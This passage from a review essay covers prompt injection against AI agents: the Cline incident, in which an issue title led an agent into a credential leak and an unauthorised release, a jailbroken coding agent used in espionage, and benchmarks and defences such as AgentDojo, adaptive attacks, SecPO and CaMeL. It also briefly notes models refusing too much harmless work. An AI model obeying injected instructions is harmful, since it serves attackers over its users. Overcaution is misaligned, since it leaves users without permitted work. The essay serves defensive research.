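By then someone else had used it. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Michael Bargury (2026) describes a deleted issue that he recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown person had opened the issue on 28 January and put instructions in its title for the agent to install a package containing the attacker's code. The instructions were apparently copied from a test project that Khan had left public. In Bargury's reconstruction, the attacker then planted files in a storage area that Cline's build jobs shared, and the nightly release job loaded those files and leaked the credentials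 that Cline used to publish its software.

Bargury couldn't recover the attacker's scripts, so the middle of this account is partly inference. It fits the odd failures Khan saw in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February.

Cline told Khan on 11 February that it had revoked all its old credentials, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the still-active credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, records no other change to the program. The altered version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

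The harm was small. Developers got software they hadn't asked for, but OpenClaw isn't malicious. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards, because the same account had just targeted a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bounty hunters. Even so, few bounty programmes would accept a demonstration on thousands of strangers' computers, and a criminal with the same credentials could have published much more harmful software.

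The attacker gained access through prompt injection and then exploited familiar weaknesses. Khan wrote that the individual components were "not new". Six months earlier, Lynch and Harang had similarly told their Black Hat audience that most AI vulnerabilities need ordinary ones to have any impact. Cline could have prevented the theft by giving the agent fewer permissions, keeping the release job away from shared files or responding to emailed warnings.

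Most other well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. In June 2025 Aim Labs showed that an outsider could steal confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, by sending its user an email, even if the user didn't click on anything. Stanford's lecture presents this as a vulnerability and mentions no victims. The six attacks that Chang and colleagues analysed were also demonstrations. In one, a GitHub issue caused an agent to copy private files into a public project.

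Including attacks that merely use AI would inflate the list of incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The agent did 80–90% of the work without human help. The group first defeated the model's safeguards by jailbreaking it, but the targets were other organisations' computer systems, which need not have been running any AI.

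### Did prompt injection bring in security practitioners?

Security specialists noticed early. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) explained prompt injection to hobbyist hackers four days after Willison named it, and opened with the comparison to SQL injection. The security firm NCC Group published a paper on the attack that December, two months before Greshake and colleagues published theirs.

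Security organisations then began to recognise these attacks officially. The public catalogue that security teams use to track flaws lists one in PandasAI, a data-analysis tool, as CVE-2024-12366. PandasAI turned users' questions into code and ran it, so an attacker could take over the machine by asking a malicious question. By December 2025, as David C notes, prompt injection was first on the list of risks for language-model applications kept by OWASP, which is best known for its advice on web security. Chang and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy had ten authors, seven of whom worked at the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products.

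The people in the Cline case are better evidence of how practitioners came to the subject. Khan had previously researched GitHub's build system and written a tool for exploiting its shared storage. The attacker had targeted New Relic a day or so before Cline, using a branch name (a label for a version of the code) that the system would run as a command, and then tried prompt injection. Both people could use skills they already had, and neither needed to know how to compute a gradient.

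People have also moved from research into security practice. Kai Greshake, who had studied indirect prompt injection at a university and a private company, was on NVIDIA's red team by 2025.

None of this shows how many practitioners entered the field, because there is no comparable count from before September 2022. Lists, catalogue entries and conference talks measure attention, which can grow without any change in the number of attacks. Some security staff had also worked with machine learning long before then, running spam filters and phishing detectors. In 2020, Microsoft researchers had surveyed companies about attacks on models.

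Other causes are also plausible. Greshake and colleagues described new products appearing almost daily in the months after ChatGPT's release, and security teams have to protect whatever their employers install. Employers and customers want AI, standards bodies have begun to publish security requirements for it, and attackers now use it. Any of these would have drawn in practitioners even if models had been immune to injection.

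Deployment alone can't explain why security practitioners entered the field. Companies had widely deployed image classifiers and malware detectors by 2020, and most security teams still ignored attacks on them. Prompt injection gave those teams a flaw they could test with their existing skills, in products that could send email and run commands. This is a good explanation for why practitioners took up this attack, but a weaker one for why they started working on AI at all.

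Stanford's lecture, from May 2026 or later, fits this reading. It calls prompt injection a "classic security problem" and groups it with buffer overflows, a decades-old kind of software flaw. But it covers adversarial examples first and at length, so prompt injection has not replaced them as a subject.

### What practitioners think now

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The participants worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. The researchers asked how these teams used language models and about five risks, such as invented facts and leaked data. They deliberately left out prompt injection, but many participants brought it up.

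In 2020, by contrast, an analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that attacks on models looked "futuristic", but the two studies' participants aren't comparable. Thurner and colleagues accepted only people who had already used language models, and found many of them through their own contacts. They also didn't report exactly how many participants mentioned injection. Participants who warned about injection cited demonstrations, and the researchers classed it as a risk they anticipated rather than one they had experienced. The risk that participants rated highest was that analysts would trust a model too much and miss an ordinary attack.

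In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no significant difference. This is thin evidence that security practitioners are now driving the field, because the researchers ran six comparisons on 12 people. A standard correction for that many tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, and the two security results had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035.

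The survey is also a poor guide to current opinion because Kakkad and colleagues recruited some participants at a conference in 2023. They asked the eight participants who had worked with neural networks which attack was most likely, and five chose poisoning of the training data, which was also the top answer in Microsoft's interviews in 2020.

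## What tests of language model defences did to researchers' views

Demonstrations on real products showed that prompt injection could work, but they gave no success rates and no way to compare defences. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to measure how often attacks succeed and how much useful work an agent still does.

The agent works in one of four simulated settings (an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank), each with its own tools and invented data. The user asks for something, such as paying a bill. Something the agent reads along the way contains an instruction from the attacker, such as sending money to another account. Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, so 97 tasks gave

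$$40 \times 6 + 21 \times 5 + 20 \times 7 + 16 \times 9 = 629 \text{ cases}$$

Each agent gets three scores. Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks it completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 attack cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. Attack success is the share of those cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that never did anything would score zero on all three, so a low attack success rate means little without the other two scores. Less capable models looked safer in the first tests partly because they failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

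Software determines the result of each case by checking the simulated data afterwards, for instance to see whether the money has moved. Some other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent could fool the judge too.

Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, an injected message succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names. When either name was wrong, the rate was about 23%. A very simple defence, in which the agent chose its tools before reading anything untrusted, reduced the success rate to 7.5%. If the user wants a summary of some emails, the agent keeps the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it, so an injected instruction to forward something has no effect. The defence can't help in the 17% of cases where the user's task needs the same tools as the attack.

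Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a fixed set of attacks would not be a fair test, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AutoDojo* that most later papers on defences used only the attacks supplied with such benchmarks.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested language model defences much as Carlini and two co-authors had tested image classifier defences in 2018. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success near zero, and chose an attack to suit each one. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the 12.

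| How the defence works | Example | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks or repeats text so that the model keeps to the user's task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | PIGuard | Not given | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about | MELON | Not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

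In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes injections, scores how close each came to succeeding, and revises the best ones. In the version that broke Meta-SecAlign, another language model did the revising. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. On a subset of scenarios where automated search could be compared with the participants, it succeeded in 69%. Gradients, the best tool for attacking image classifiers, were unreliable against language models because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

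Researchers learned nothing new from the broken defences, because Athalye and colleagues had already taught the same lesson in 2018. The success of human attackers was a bigger change, since algorithms that needed little computation had always beaten people at fooling image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues concluded that testing a language model defence has more in common with computer security, where experts tailor attacks by hand, than with research on adversarial examples. They also thought adaptive testing was in a worse state than it had been in the image field ten years earlier.

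Their tests favoured the attacker, who had plenty of computing power and could see how confident a filter was. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Ma and colleagues simulated a more realistic attacker, who learns only whether an injection worked and doesn't know which defence is in use. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of these adaptive attacks succeeded. Attacks worked much more often when the user left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do whatever a message said.

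### Training a more resistant model

SecPO, a newer method that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026, suggests that Meta-SecAlign had a 96% attack success rate because its training was too weak, not because training can't work as a defence.

Both methods give the model a text with a planted instruction and two possible answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker. The model learns to prefer the first. Both also penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour, so that it stays useful. Meta-SecAlign measured that drift on the text with the injection still in it. The original model tends to obey injections, so the penalty pulled the new model back towards the behaviour that the training was meant to remove. SecPO aims instead at an ideal model that treats an injected text as if the injection weren't there:

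$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{injected text}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(\text{answer} \mid \text{clean text})$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. The researchers planted the injections themselves, so they have the clean text and can calculate the right-hand side.

Chen and colleagues also used adversarial training, the approach behind both image defences that survived in 2018. For each training example, an attacking model tried 240 injections against the current version of the model, which then trained on the strongest one. They did this with a small Llama model, then reused the injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

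For the larger model, SecPO's maximum reported attack success was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. Both figures come from SEP, an instruction-following test in which the model uses no tools, but they come from different attacks. The first attack, with up to 800 tries per case, had a success rate of 13.3% against SecPO and 93.7% against Meta-SecAlign. The second, with ten tries, had a success rate of 1.8% against SecPO and 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The gap between the two models under the first attack is almost the same as the gap between their maximums, and under the second it is wider.

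The AgentDojo result is more relevant to agents. With up to 800 tries per case, attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases against SecPO, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% against the undefended model. With only 80 cases, 8.8% is seven successes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The defended model completed 90.7% of the harmless tasks, about the same as the undefended one.

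The test conditions were fairly favourable to the defence. The software always identified the untrusted text for the model, and the researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. They also tested their own defence, using attacks that adjust automatically to the model's answers. The contest held by Nasr and colleagues suggests that skilled outsiders would find more successful attacks.

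Most of the injections that still worked presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. Finding a successful one cost $34.90 on average, up from $5.92, but that is still unlikely to deter a thief. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can be very robust on its own, but they don't consider prompt injection solved. They also found that some commercial models refuse too much harmless work. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must change their plans in response to what they read, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%.

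### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Other researchers assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and try to prevent this from causing harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, gave as one reason that nobody had made image classifiers immune to adversarial examples after more than a decade of research. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action.

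The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees. In one, the agent settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An instruction hidden in the calendar can't add a third step or change the recipient, though it can still alter the body of the email. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. In another design, a separate model with no tools reads each document and may return only a yes or no, so no instruction can get through. The paper also recommends older precautions, such as giving a program the fewest permissions it needs and running it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can do little damage.

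*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes the idea further with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the system fixes a flaw in a design Willison proposed two years earlier. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. In Willison's design, one model plans the work and uses the tools, while a second model with no tools reads the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can still replace Bob's address with their own, and the assistant will follow its plan and send the document to the attacker.

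CaMeL deals with this in four steps:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. The second model reads the notes and extracts the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted addresses, the software blocks the message or asks the user.

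This process doesn't need to recognise an injection, so rewording one doesn't help the attacker. Tracking where data came from is an established security technique, and it gives a guarantee that training can't. But the guarantee covers only the actions that the policies cover. Debenedetti and colleagues had already pointed out that designs of this kind can't stop text in a hotel listing from leading the model to recommend that hotel. For the same reason, these designs wouldn't stop the false invoice total that Chang and colleagues describe.

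The protection also makes agents less useful. The planning model writes its program before any results come back, so it needs information about their format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to every tool's description before its agents worked reasonably well. Somebody must also write and maintain the policies, and people who have to approve many actions may start approving everything. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), model fees for 17 computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each, were $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with another defence, Fides.

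The loss is greater for coding agents. The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer shows the agent only a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of perhaps 30 characters at most, and no outside documentation or example code. The researchers think general-purpose agents cannot yet be secured, and advise companies to build agents for particular jobs.

Independent tests of these systems have produced conflicting results. Ma and colleagues examined five defences that had almost completely stopped fixed attacks, and only Progent, which restricts an agent's use of tools, also withstood adaptive ones. In *INFUSE* (2026), neither Progent nor a defence modelled on CaMeL clearly and consistently reduced attack success across five models, and Progent cut task completion by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models measured. Only a defence built into the model helped.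 *INFUSE* adapted both systems to its own setting and does not extend the result to other versions, but the result does show that a sound design can provide no protection after someone else rebuilds it.

### Toy problems and real ones

Florian Tramèr, of ETH Zurich, is an author of AgentDojo, *The Attacker Moves Second*, the CaMeL paper and the design-patterns paper, and Carlini is an author of two of them. Both also helped write a pessimistic assessment of the field, which first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. These papers are good evidence of what some leading researchers think, but they come from a small group.

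Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Prompt injection is harder to define because attackers can write anything they like. It has no equivalent of the norm bound used for adversarial examples, so researchers have no agreed simple version of the problem for comparing defences. It is harder to solve because most attacks are handwritten and depend on context, and defenders end up training on the attacks they already know. It is harder to evaluate because tests need a realistic simulated environment, which is expensive to build, and because companies change their models without notice, so results may be impossible to repeat.

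Prompt injection is probably the mildest of their examples. They concede that the attacker's goal is often clear, and AgentDojo can use software to check whether an agent sent an email, whereas with jailbreaks someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. SecPO also weakens their case. It used automated attacks to train an openly available model, which then resisted kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. "Not making any progress" is too strong a description of the field by late 2026.

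Rando and colleagues list four opposing views:

- The problems look harder because researchers are at last working on real ones. They could have invented artificial limits for language models too, such as a maximum length for an injection, but mostly chose not to.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image errors, because some outputs are never acceptable. The reply is that an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless ones.
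- Several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
- Newer models are already harder to attack. The reply is that this improves the average case and has barely changed the worst one.

The first argument is the most persuasive, and Rando and colleagues don't really rebut it. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had asked for threat models based on real attackers. Prompt injection gave researchers such a threat model, but they lost the simple measurements that had made image research easy to compare.

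Biggio drew the same contrast in the October 2025 keynote. Earlier work studied "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation" and still made little progress in 20 years. Attacks on language models are more realistic, but security is ill-defined and so harder to evaluate. Biggio thinks any model is hard to secure in isolation, except perhaps where inputs are simple and attackers have little freedom. One of Biggio's examples is a filter for SQL injection, whose robustness to adversarial inputs rose from 40% to over 90%.

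Research on a realistic subject may still not matter. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) discussed tests of whether language models can help criminals break into computers, rather than whether criminals can attack the models. They saw researchers treating a model's ability to complete a task as proof of danger, without asking whether criminals would use it or how much harm would follow. They compared this with work on adversarial examples. By their count, over 7,700 papers citing Szegedy's 2013 paper dealt with adversarial examples in image classification, yet they knew of no documented case of a malicious attacker using gradients to harm a working system.

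Part of their argument is now out of date. They wrote in January 2025 that criminals seemed to make little use of language models for phishing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign run largely by its own coding agent. Their point about measurement still applies to AgentDojo, whose scores measure how often attempted attacks succeed but not how often people will attempt them.

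### Protecting products and understanding models

Rando and colleagues recommend that every paper state whether it aims to protect real systems or to improve scientific understanding. In work on protecting real systems, an attack can be worth reporting even if nobody can define the harm precisely, provided the danger is clear. For improving scientific understanding, they prefer narrow problems with exact definitions, like the norm-bounded images.

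To a scientist, the rise in attack success against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96% shows that the model had learned to resist particular attacks without learning to ignore instructions in data. A company choosing a filter needs to consider more than how often adaptive attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues studied suggest that there are many such attackers. But a company shouldn't let an agent move money just because a filter is in place.

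Companies can use the SecPO model, and one of its results is scientifically interesting. Chen and colleagues trained it only on written injections, then tested it on commands placed inside images. These attacks always failed against SecPO, but they succeeded in 77–100% of cases against the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign, depending on the attacker's goal. This suggests that SecPO had learned something more general than the wording of the attacks.

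CaMeL and the design patterns are almost entirely about securing products. They leave the model as easy to fool as before and reveal little about why it is fooled. But with them, a bank can stop its assistant from paying strangers even though adversarial examples remain unsolved. This limits Rando and colleagues' conclusion that if researchers can't solve carefully defined problems, there is little hope for the broader ones of language model security. That conclusion may still be true of making models robust.
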